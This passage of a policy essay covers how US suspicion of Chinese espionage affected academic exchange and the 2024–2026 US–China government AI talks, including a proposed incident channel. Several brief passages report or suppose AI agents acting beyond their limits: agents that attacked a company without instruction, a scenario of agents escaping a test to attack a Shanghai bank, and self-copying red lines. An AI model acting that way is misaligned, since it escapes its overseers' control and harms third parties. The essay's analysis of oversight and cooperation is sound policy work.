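Other differences make cooperation on AI look easier. Chinese developers are much closer to the American frontier than Chinese weapons scientists were in 1994, and they publish a lot. American researchers therefore have more to gain from talking to them. An official who had to sign a letter calling such an exchange mutually beneficial would have better evidence than anyone could offer General Qian.

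## What suspicion of espionage has done to scientific exchange

Nearly twenty years after the exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories collapsed, the US Justice Department started looking for Chinese espionage in ordinary university departments. By then, tens of thousands of American researchers had worked with colleagues in China, enough for social scientists to measure how the suspicion affected them.

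### The China Initiative in court

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It soon led to cases against academics, many of them over paperwork, such as a grant application that left out a post at a Chinese university. According to department figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021), prosecutors had charged 12 people at academic institutions by September 2021 and convicted four. They offered no evidence of espionage or theft in those four cases. The legal scholar Rowe studied the prosecutions of professors and found that no professor was charged with economic espionage.

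The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, whom the FBI arrested in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of leaving Chinese activities off a 2017 grant application. They dropped the case a year later, reportedly after the Department of Energy told them that its rules hadn't required him to list those activities (FYI, American Institute of Physics). Chen went back to work but gave up award-winning research on semiconductor materials because the subject had become too sensitive (interview, Alabama Public Radio, 2024).

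Other cases ended in minor convictions. *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down* (Thomas, 2022) describes three from a single week. A judge threw out the remaining fraud counts against a Kansas chemist but let a false-statement verdict stand. A materials scientist in Texas admitted making false statements to NASA and was sentenced to the 13 months already served. A mathematician in Illinois got a year's probation over an unreported Chinese bank account. The courts found at the time that these people had broken rules, but the rules were about disclosure.

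Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the Justice Department's China Initiative in February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) defended the prosecutors' motives and said that China's government "stands apart" from other threats. An internal review found no sign of racial bias, according to CBS News' *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*. But Olsen thought that grouping the cases under one China label had helped create a harmful impression that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard.

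An attempt in Congress to revive the China Initiative failed in January 2026 (Chemistry World, *Bid to resurrect US government’s controversial ‘China Initiative’ fails*), but the investigations may have resumed without it. In June, Robert Fisher, a defence lawyer and former prosecutor, described a "large uptick" in inquiries into researchers with links to China, most of which had not led to charges (Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). This is one lawyer's impression, and nobody has published a count of these inquiries.

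### What Chinese-American scientists said

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Finds it harder to recruit top international students than five years before | 86% |
| Does not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worries about collaborating with China | 65% |
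| Has thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wants to avoid applying for federal grants (past recipients only) | 45% |
| Is afraid to conduct research | 42% |

Of the 445 who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66 per cent feared that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. Engineers and computer scientists were among the most likely to avoid the grants.

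The survey shows that there was fear among Chinese-American scientists, but it is weaker evidence of how common that fear was. No complete list of these scientists exists to sample from, and Xie and colleagues warn that frightened people were probably more likely to respond. The survey also can't show that the Initiative alone caused the fear. Respondents cited anti-Asian hate and violence, which the pandemic had made much worse, as a reason for feeling unsafe almost as often as they cited government investigations.

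Although some scientists considered leaving, the vast majority stayed. Xie and colleagues used scientists' addresses on more than two million papers to track their moves, and found that returns to China, which had been rising for years, rose faster after 2018 in most fields. Among junior scientists, the yearly number had already reached four to five times its 2005–2010 level by 2018, when China was offering returning scientists money and prestige. The China Initiative may have given scientists another reason to return, in addition to those incentives.

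### What happened to their work

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) looked at behaviour instead of attitudes. It studied a separate campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In August 2018 the NIH's director wrote to universities asking them to investigate undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the inquiries had involved at least 214 scientists, and 90 per cent of the cases concerned China.

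The study compared 35,140 senior life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published only with other foreigners. It used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change for scientists with Chinese ties) − (change for the others)

Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes whatever affected both equally. For example, citations of new papers fell for everyone because recent papers have had less time to collect them. On a logarithmic scale they fell by 0.96 for scientists with Chinese ties and by 0.87 for the rest, so the effect is −0.96 − (−0.87) = −0.09, or roughly 9 per cent. After adjusting for ethnicity and earlier output, Jia and colleagues estimate the loss at 10.5 per cent. The number of medical papers fell by only about 2 per cent.

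There is good reason to think politics caused much of this. The two groups had moved in parallel until 2019, when the gap opened, a year before the pandemic. It was widest in fields that depended most on NIH money and Chinese co-authors. More work with other countries did not make up for the lost work with China.

But the study can't isolate the effect of the NIH letter. The China Initiative and a trade war began the same year, and China's strict pandemic rules later made joint work harder for scientists with collaborators in China but not for the comparison group. Jia and colleagues also can't tell whether the affected scientists wrote weaker papers or whether other scientists became reluctant to cite them.

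The damage was no greater at universities with publicly reported investigations than at others. Most of the 12 scientists the team interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with China. Some thought they had to choose between federal funding and working with Chinese colleagues, although the rules allowed both.

The NIH inquiries officially concerned foreign influence from any country, but scientists could see that nine in ten cases involved China, so the neutral wording seems to have done little to reassure them.

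*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond medicine. It matched 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked with other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of that group had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the other. The losses were concentrated in areas such as engineering, computing and physics.

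Many changed subject, as Chen did. Doing so protected funding for scientists in less sensitive fields, but not for those in areas like nanotechnology and electronics. The study measures money awarded, so it doesn't show how much of the lost funding came from agencies rejecting these scientists' applications and how much from the scientists no longer applying. Answers to Xie and colleagues' survey suggest that at least some stopped applying.

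### Joint work on AI safety

None of these studies measured AI safety research. The closest figures come from Bucknall and colleagues, who counted foreign co-authors on American safety papers and found that China remained the largest source throughout the China Initiative.

That is mildly reassuring, but a country can remain the top partner while joint work declines. China was also America's most important partner in the life sciences, and its share of American papers there began to fall after 2019. No comparable count of safety papers seems to cover 2025 or 2026. Papers also come out some time after researchers decide to work together, so a drop in new collaborations that began in 2025 might only now be showing.

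### Who may meet whom

Companies as well as governments have placed more restrictions on contact since 2022. Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave staff new advice on spies this year, such as avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. Some companies discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad.

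Incidents prompted the advice. In one, an engineer in Google's AI division reported a woman who had approached him at a gym, and the company later told him she was most likely a spy. The newspaper's sources named Russia, Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China. Still, a safety researcher who follows the advice strictly will get little out of an international workshop, where the main purpose is to talk to strangers.

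Labs may also vet staff more closely. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told agencies to offer vetting help to AI companies that want it, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. American security clearances treat close relatives abroad as a possible risk, so a lab that used the government's criteria would flag many of its Chinese-born staff.

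Access to models depends on ownership too. In September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations more than half owned by companies from China or other unsupported countries from using its models, wherever those organisations operate. The rule makes distillation harder, but it also stops a Chinese-owned research group in Singapore from probing Claude for flaws through an ordinary account.

Sanctions can disrupt scholarly work even where they allow it. After the US government put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, the IEEE, a large engineering society, barred the company's employees from reviewing papers. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department explained the rules. The episode suggests that officials can limit such disruption with little effort by explaining early what is legal.

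Visas are a firmer barrier. A May 2020 proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support Beijing's "military-civil fusion" strategy, and President Biden kept it. Two Republican senators now want to go further at the Energy Department's national laboratories, where Chinese nationals made more than 5,000 visits in fiscal 2025, according to *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026).

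China also restricts travel. Since 15 September 2026, its government has been able to stop citizens from leaving if it thinks they endanger the country's industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek already faced travel limits. In late September, Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children now needed permission even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

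American talk of Chinese spies doesn't obviously explain these limits. Beijing feared losing people and technology, much as Washington does. Bloomberg linked that worry to Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese start-up Manus, which the Chinese government later forced Meta to undo. So some contact would probably have been lost even if no American had called China the main threat.

### The cost to labs that employ Chinese-born researchers

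American AI depends heavily on people who grew up in China. Xie and colleagues report that Chinese students on temporary visas earned 17 per cent of all American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, and that about 87 per cent of such graduates have stayed in the United States to work. The think tank MacroPolo found that slightly more of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China than in the United States.

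A lab that makes Chinese-born researchers feel suspected can lose them, and limits on outgoing data don't stop a researcher from taking years of experience to a new job in Beijing. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at UCLA, returned to China and now heads Peking University's AI institute. An article widely shared on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending such scientists home. A departure like Zhu's transfers far more know-how than a conference would, though he may have gone anyway, given what Chinese universities were offering.

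Suspicion can also weaken security directly. The Google engineer's case came to light because he trusted his employer enough to report it. A Chinese-born colleague who expected to be suspected might not report a similar approach, or pressure on relatives in China. Olsen made the same point about the Justice Department, which had lost the trust of communities that Beijing itself targets.

Screening for Chinese ties would also miss people from other countries. Prosecutors accuse an engineer who is a Saudi national of hiding a recorder in an OpenAI conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and nobody has charged him with acting for a foreign government.

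### The channels between experts

Three channels for discussing AI safety opened after the China Initiative ended, while Washington was tightening its chip controls.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. Chinese participants have included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, both at Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, the group agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. In Shanghai in July 2025, it asked developers to give safety assurances before deployment and asked governments to set verifiable red lines.

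The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence. About 30 governments nominated experts to advise on the first full edition, published in January 2025. China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Yao and Zhang were senior advisers. The report recommends no policies, which makes it easier for scientists from rival states to work on it. It gives both governments a common description of what researchers know and where they disagree.

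The Singapore Consensus came from a conference in April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed research priorities. Scientists from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences met staff from American labs. The paper divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release, and identifies subjects where even competitors would gain by sharing.

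So suspicion hasn't stopped senior scientists from talking. But they mostly discussed published knowledge, which few security officials would want to protect, and nobody had to open a lab or hand over a model. They are also eminent enough to survive criticism that might end a younger researcher's career.

Participants also didn't need American visas, since the first four dialogues took place in Britain, China and Italy, and the consensus meeting in Singapore. China's new travel rules may be a bigger obstacle. Yao's seniority may help with permission to travel, but the rules are meant to keep people like DeepSeek's engineers, who know how a frontier model is trained, in China.

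### How much the exchanges leaked

Defenders of stricter rules can point to real cases. In November 2021, according to a list kept by the USC US-China Institute, a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal trade secrets. Xu targeted aviation companies and used scientific contact as his means of spying, drawing their engineers to China with invitations to speak at a university.

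The broader figures are harder to interpret. In 2022 the FBI director said that more than 2,000 investigations concerned Chinese attempts to steal information and technology (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). But in nearly three years the China Initiative produced only 16 prosecutions for economic espionage or trade-secret theft, with four convictions or guilty pleas by September 2021. The convictions are a minimum count of real cases, because the FBI may settle many cases quietly or have suspects it can't reach. The count of open investigations may be too high, because it includes suspicions that could prove unfounded.

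Former officials told Congress in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Witnesses at a June hearing disagreed about how to respond, and some cautioned against broad measures aimed at China (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

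Some exchange has given China valuable technology without any theft. Bucknall and colleagues note that American joint ventures significantly boosted China's technology industry. Microsoft opened a research institute in Beijing in 1998, and its first head later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. But in 2015 a team at the institute invented deep residual networks, which let developers train much deeper models, and published the design openly. A ban on such contact would have deprived Americans of that work too.

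The broad campaign seems to have done universities more harm than good. It uncovered very little theft, and tens of thousands of scientists who had broken no rule seem to have lost funding or done less influential work because of it. Thorp (2022), editor of the *Science* journals, reached a similar conclusion in *The China Initiative must end*.

University scientists expect to publish most of what they learn, which leaves a spy with little to take. Frontier labs have weights and training methods worth stealing, so the universities' record can't show that similar openness would be safe for them. That record is a better guide to safety workshops, where people discuss published work. Xu's method is a reason to check who is behind an invitation and what the speaker will be asked to explain, which a lab can do without screening anyone by birthplace.

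## The US–China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Scientists can hold a workshop in Singapore while their governments quarrel, but official talks are harder because a government has to meet publicly with one it accuses of theft. This makes official talks a good test of whether the accusations damage cooperation. The strong claim is that Washington can't accuse China of theft and also talk to it about AI safety. A weaker claim is that the talks can go ahead but achieve less because of the accusations.

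The table pairs each meeting with the American accusations or restrictions that preceded it.

| Meeting | Accusation or restriction | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Chip controls | No announced agreement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Chip controls | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | White House accusation of large-scale distillation, a month earlier | Promise of a dialogue |
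| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Advisory naming six Chinese companies, 12 days before the first meeting | Dialogue established, incident channel agreed |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | New chip curbs, three days earlier | Understanding on military AI, according to Washington |

### Geneva, Lima and a two-year gap

At Geneva, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania. MacCarthy and Schonander call this a mismatch, saying that the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought political officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the agencies involved, describes both delegations as short of technical expertise.

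The two accounts agree that Beijing sent the Foreign Ministry's America desk to Geneva. The ministry also has an arms control department, whose head co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The choice of the America desk suggests that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington.

Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought the policy wise, and the diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce it. That made the statement easy to agree on, but it also means the statement probably changed little about how either country runs its arsenal.

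The Geneva channel lapsed after the US administration changed in January 2025. Asia Society attributes this to the fact that diplomats and White House staff had run it, and no agency with its own technical knowledge and authority had a stake in continuing it. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks to resume. A month later, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Neither spoke for the government, but their appeals suggest that Washington was the more reluctant side.

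The pause in talks does not fit well with the strong version of the claim that treating China as an espionage threat undermines AI safety cooperation. The talks lapsed more than a year before the US government made its formal accusations against China in 2026, and the two countries' leaders agreed to restart them a month after the first accusation.

### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Bessent named trade, investment and the planned AI talks as the summit's three most important achievements.

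The two governments described the plan differently. Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda, though Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, had said before the summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Asia Society noted that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington issued no matching statement. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a similar difference in the rest of the summit, with the Americans promoting deals while the Chinese promoted a doctrine.

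Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took eighteen to begin. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two sides would meet before Xi's autumn visit. Asia Times expected intellectual property to be near the top of the leaders' agenda, alongside the risks of frontier models. So the governments were preparing to discuss alleged theft and safety in the same round of diplomacy.

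On 8 September the three American agencies published their distillation advisory, and Beijing called the accusation groundless. The meeting still went ahead on 20 September, at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) was a report on trade that mentioned AI in one sentence at the end.

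The two sides had added AI to an existing series of trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the countries' economic and trade consultations, which were in their eighth round (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that the two sides could take up distillation at later meetings, once they trusted each other more.

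### The channel agreed in Washington

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The White House listed the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own list a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, which nearly match. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

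The two governments also name the technology differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese text still uses "AI".

CBS News found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, though the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the leaders had not reached a formal AI agreement and argued that the two governments needed to talk regularly. China was more positive, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American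 leadership.

### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit group in New York, that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them. He also warned against "illusions" about the countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release was the most substantial subject either government had publicly proposed for the dialogue.

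Conditions then worsened on 16 November, when the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

Trump and Xi still met for an hour on 19 November, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the meeting as warm. Bessent said afterwards that the Nvidia affair hadn't come up. He told CNBC that the leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

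If both leaders agreed to this, they went further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both governments endorsed the Lima statement, while the evidence for the new agreement is largely Bessent's account. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out nine days later that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The word "involved" is also weak, since it could describe an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds.

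It is unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count the leaders' conversation as the session. The Chinese account mentions no session. In a 24 November column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri still described the next round as set for that month. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session or any exchange of testing practices by early December. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

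### Did the accusations narrow the results?

This record counts against the strong claim. Formal accusations came before the meetings in Beijing and New York, and an alleged spy scandal came before the one in Shenzhen, but the leaders or their ministers still met and discussed AI.

The weaker claim, that accusations limit what the talks can achieve, has more support. In 2026 the governments produced a dialogue, a plan for an alert line and an unwritten understanding about soldiers, but they agreed on no joint research or tests. Yet the results of 2024 were even narrower, when American accusations about AI were milder. If accusations were the main limit, the later talks should have produced less than the earlier ones.

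That comparison is too simple, because the danger had also grown. Governments that had seen what Mythos could do to software, and had watched American AI agents attack a company without being told to, had reason to want much more from the talks in 2026 than in 2024. Accusations could have limited what the talks achieved, even though they achieved more than before.

Asia Society thinks Chinese hacking of American infrastructure, distillation and the long history of commercial theft make cyber operations especially sensitive to discuss. Yet cyber risk is also one of the main dangers that led the governments to talk. Asia Society considers nuclear and biological risks a better opportunity for talks, because neither country wants others to acquire the means to cause such harm.

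Asia Society gives two more examples. Chinese researchers say they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, which US officials easily take as a request for sensitive technology. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the Chinese institutes skilled in testing, has been on the US Entity List since 2025, which would make it an awkward partner. In these cases, the two governments can still meet, but suspicion and the rules that follow from it reduce what they can discuss. This is analysts' judgment, and no official has publicly said that the two sides dropped a subject because of the accusations.

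### Why the talks resumed

The usual explanation for the 2026 talks is alarm at Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's announcement of the model on 7 April the turning point, and Trump visited Beijing five weeks later. Karson and Koh think that Mythos changed the administration's approach to frontier AI and led to the June executive order, which set up a voluntary process for testing new models. They also report concern among Chinese specialists. Beijing was worried about AI for other reasons too. Its 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has named "technological loss of control" as a particular concern.

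This explanation fits Bessent's early emphasis on keeping models away from non-state actors. It accounts for Washington's change of mind better than Beijing's, because Zhao and Fu were calling for cooperation before Mythos became public.

Washington may also have agreed to talk because it felt strong enough to, but that can't explain the timing, since the Americans were also ahead in 2025, when there were no talks. Bessent has said that companies which distill American models can never get ahead, and after Shenzhen he called the American labs' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who believes this has little to lose by discussing safety with China.

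Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators gave the opposite account. They argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai in July. The timing is evidence against this too, since Trump had agreed to the dialogue two months before those partnerships were formed.

Trade probably mattered more than either. The two governments had been working towards a tariff deal all year, and AI was added to meetings that Bessent and He Lifeng were already holding. A government that wants a trade truce has a reason to keep talking despite accusations about AI, whatever it thinks about AI safety. If this is right, the talks are less resilient than they look. The truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) name the chip curbs, the unfinished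 tariff deal and American domestic politics as threats to it.

Another possible reason the talks produced so little is bureaucratic weakness, which Asia Society stresses and calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models are not the ones who can give orders.

Most of the US government's expertise in testing models is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI has no power over a model's release, and labs give it access voluntarily. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. China has no equivalent agency. Its closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that does not itself test models.

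Asia Society doesn't present weak bureaucracy as an alternative explanation to mistrust, and it can't be the whole explanation. The same American centre, under its earlier name, ran a joint model test with Britain's institute, so a weak bureaucracy evidently didn't stop it from working with an ally.

Trump's views also limited the talks. At Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)). A president who dislikes global rules would have resisted an ambitious agreement with any country. But the reason he gave in September was American leadership, and China is the most obvious challenger. So rivalry with China may have limited the talks mainly through Americans' fear of falling behind, and less through their fear of spies.

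The most likely explanation combines several of these. The governments had Mythos to discuss and trade as an occasion to meet, but Trump's dislike of rules limited the results. Accusations of theft probably removed a few subjects that might otherwise have stayed on the agenda.

### What Chinese experts asked for

Around the May summit, several Chinese scholars published their terms for cooperation. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* collected them in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The scholars don't speak for the government, but the Foreign Ministry has little technical expertise and relies heavily on outside experts.

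Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, objects to the idea of an AI race. She thinks it hides how much the two countries' AI industries depend on each other, rewards companies for neglecting safety and deepens mistrust. She also fears that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and proposes technical exchanges on testing, work on shared terms, a way to communicate about incidents, and exercises in which the two governments rehearse an AI emergency, together or separately.

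Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggests that Britain, France, Russia and other nuclear powers join the Lima statement, and that China and the United States turn it into detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. He doesn't expect a complete ban on AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons, so the two sides would have to agree on which uses to prohibit. His list of civilian topics includes AI agents that escape control, terrorism, deepfakes and unemployment, which is a lot for two governments that have struggled to hold a second session of their dialogue.

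Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets three conditions. The first is reciprocity: each side should share its methods for testing models and reporting incidents, and China won't accept being enrolled in a review system designed by Washington. The second is an agenda limited to serious dangers, including cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to infrastructure. The third is a say for other countries, especially poorer ones.

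Cai also warns against making AI security an "all-purpose justification" for restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange and the movement of talent. This is the clearest Chinese statement of the problem with adversary framing. Her list is limited to things people normally trade, publish or do in the open, and it doesn't include the protection of a lab's unpublished weights. An American lab could therefore protect its models from theft without imposing any of the restrictions she objects to.

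Her warning also applies to Beijing. China limits foreign travel by leading AI staff on grounds of technological security, which is very close to what she describes.

A fourth contribution came from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank. It cites Mythos as a sign of how fast general-purpose AI is advancing, and argues that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to lead the world towards effective rules. Of the Chinese views published that week, it sounds most like an American argument for great-power leadership, and it is in tension with Cai's third condition.

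These experts all belong to institutions whose work includes explaining China to foreigners. Asia Society points out that many of the officials who matter most for AI rarely meet Americans. China's security ministries and armed forces may see the dialogue differently from these experts.

### Keeping safety apart from other disputes

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggests that the two countries take "parallel" action. Each would describe the risks it sees and how it deals with them, then adopt whatever measures it thinks sensible. Neither would make its safety work conditional on the other's actions. MacCarthy and Schonander endorse this approach and would leave chip controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks.

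Parallel action suits rivals because it requires little trust. If an American official describes a good test of an AI model's bioweapons knowledge, Chinese developers benefit from using it even if American developers don't. It is also hard for either government to use the talks as leverage, because all it can withhold is conversation.

Parallel action is limited to what each country would be willing to do alone, which might include testing models before release but probably not delaying a powerful one for a year. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this limit for now, and would put off red lines and restrictions on release until the two sides have built some trust.

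Chris McGuire, an official in the Biden administration, is more ambitious. He wants tighter chip controls and thinks that even an escalation would not "preclude" cooperation on AI safety. Events in November partly support him, since the Commerce Department tightened the controls on a Monday and the presidents were discussing AI by Thursday. But a conversation and an alert line require very little of Beijing. McGuire also wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Beijing will probably object to those for the same reason it objected to Amodei's plan.

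Another difficulty is that the governments have put the AI dialogue in the trade talks, though experts want to protect safety talks from trade disputes. If the tariff truce collapses, the dialogue could collapse too. One advantage is that Bessent and He Lifeng can reach their presidents, which the delegates in Geneva could not easily do. But neither man's department specialises in AI, and Bessent's staff is small. The two governments might do better to keep both men as sponsors and let technical agencies meet separately, on a timetable that doesn't depend on tariffs. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly recommend delegations that combine senior officials with experts. Asia Society will be watching whether the Chinese team includes Zeng Yi, an AI safety scientist with experience at the United Nations.

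### Designing an incident channel

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but it could fail in the same ways existing hotlines have. Karson and Koh recall that China didn't answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the line between the defence ministries need 48 hours' notice. That line went unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

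Their proposed channel is designed to avoid these problems. Civilian agencies would run it, because governments are quick to suspend military contacts when relations worsen. The US State Department could lead, with technical help from CAISI, and China's Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Officials would use the line routinely, so that an emergency wouldn't be their first time using it. Reporting would be voluntary, and neither government would gain inspection rights.

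An incident, in this design, is a single event in which an AI system fails, misbehaves or falls into the wrong hands and endangers life or property so badly that it needs an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes a model that slowly gets worse but includes theft by a third party, such as a criminal group that steals a frontier model's weights and spreads them. Attacks that one government blames on another are handled elsewhere. This is a clever way to handle espionage because the two countries can treat theft as a shared danger without first settling whether one of them steals from the other.

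If AI agents from an American lab broke out of a test and started attacking a bank in Shanghai, an American official could call the Chinese contact and explain which systems the agents were using, when the attack began and how to block it. The official wouldn't have to reveal anything about how the lab trained the agents, and the call might stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war.

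An American report that a cyber incident was an accident might also fail to convince Chinese officials. A government that planned a cyberattack would have every reason to call it an accident, and a channel that excludes questions of blame can't establish who is telling the truth. Years of accusations make the innocent explanation harder to believe. Using the channel routinely would help, because Chinese officials could compare earlier American reports of less serious incidents with what they had learned themselves.

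The American government also has to know about an incident before it can report it. Karson and Koh describe incident reporting inside both countries as underdeveloped, but they would start building the channel anyway because it will take time. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan leaves out the private sector. This is a serious omission because a company will usually be the first to learn that its model has gone wrong, and it may want to keep that secret.

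Because even a perfect channel works only after an incident, Abiri wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent promised a similar exchange on testing, but neither government has yet reported one.

### Talks as a source of intelligence

Some former officials defend the talks on national security grounds. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, calls them "self-preservation". Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports her argument that Americans find out through conversation where Chinese AI is going, what has worked and what has failed. Without it, she said, they would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

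The first half of this is sensible, and it may win support from members of Congress who care nothing for cooperation.

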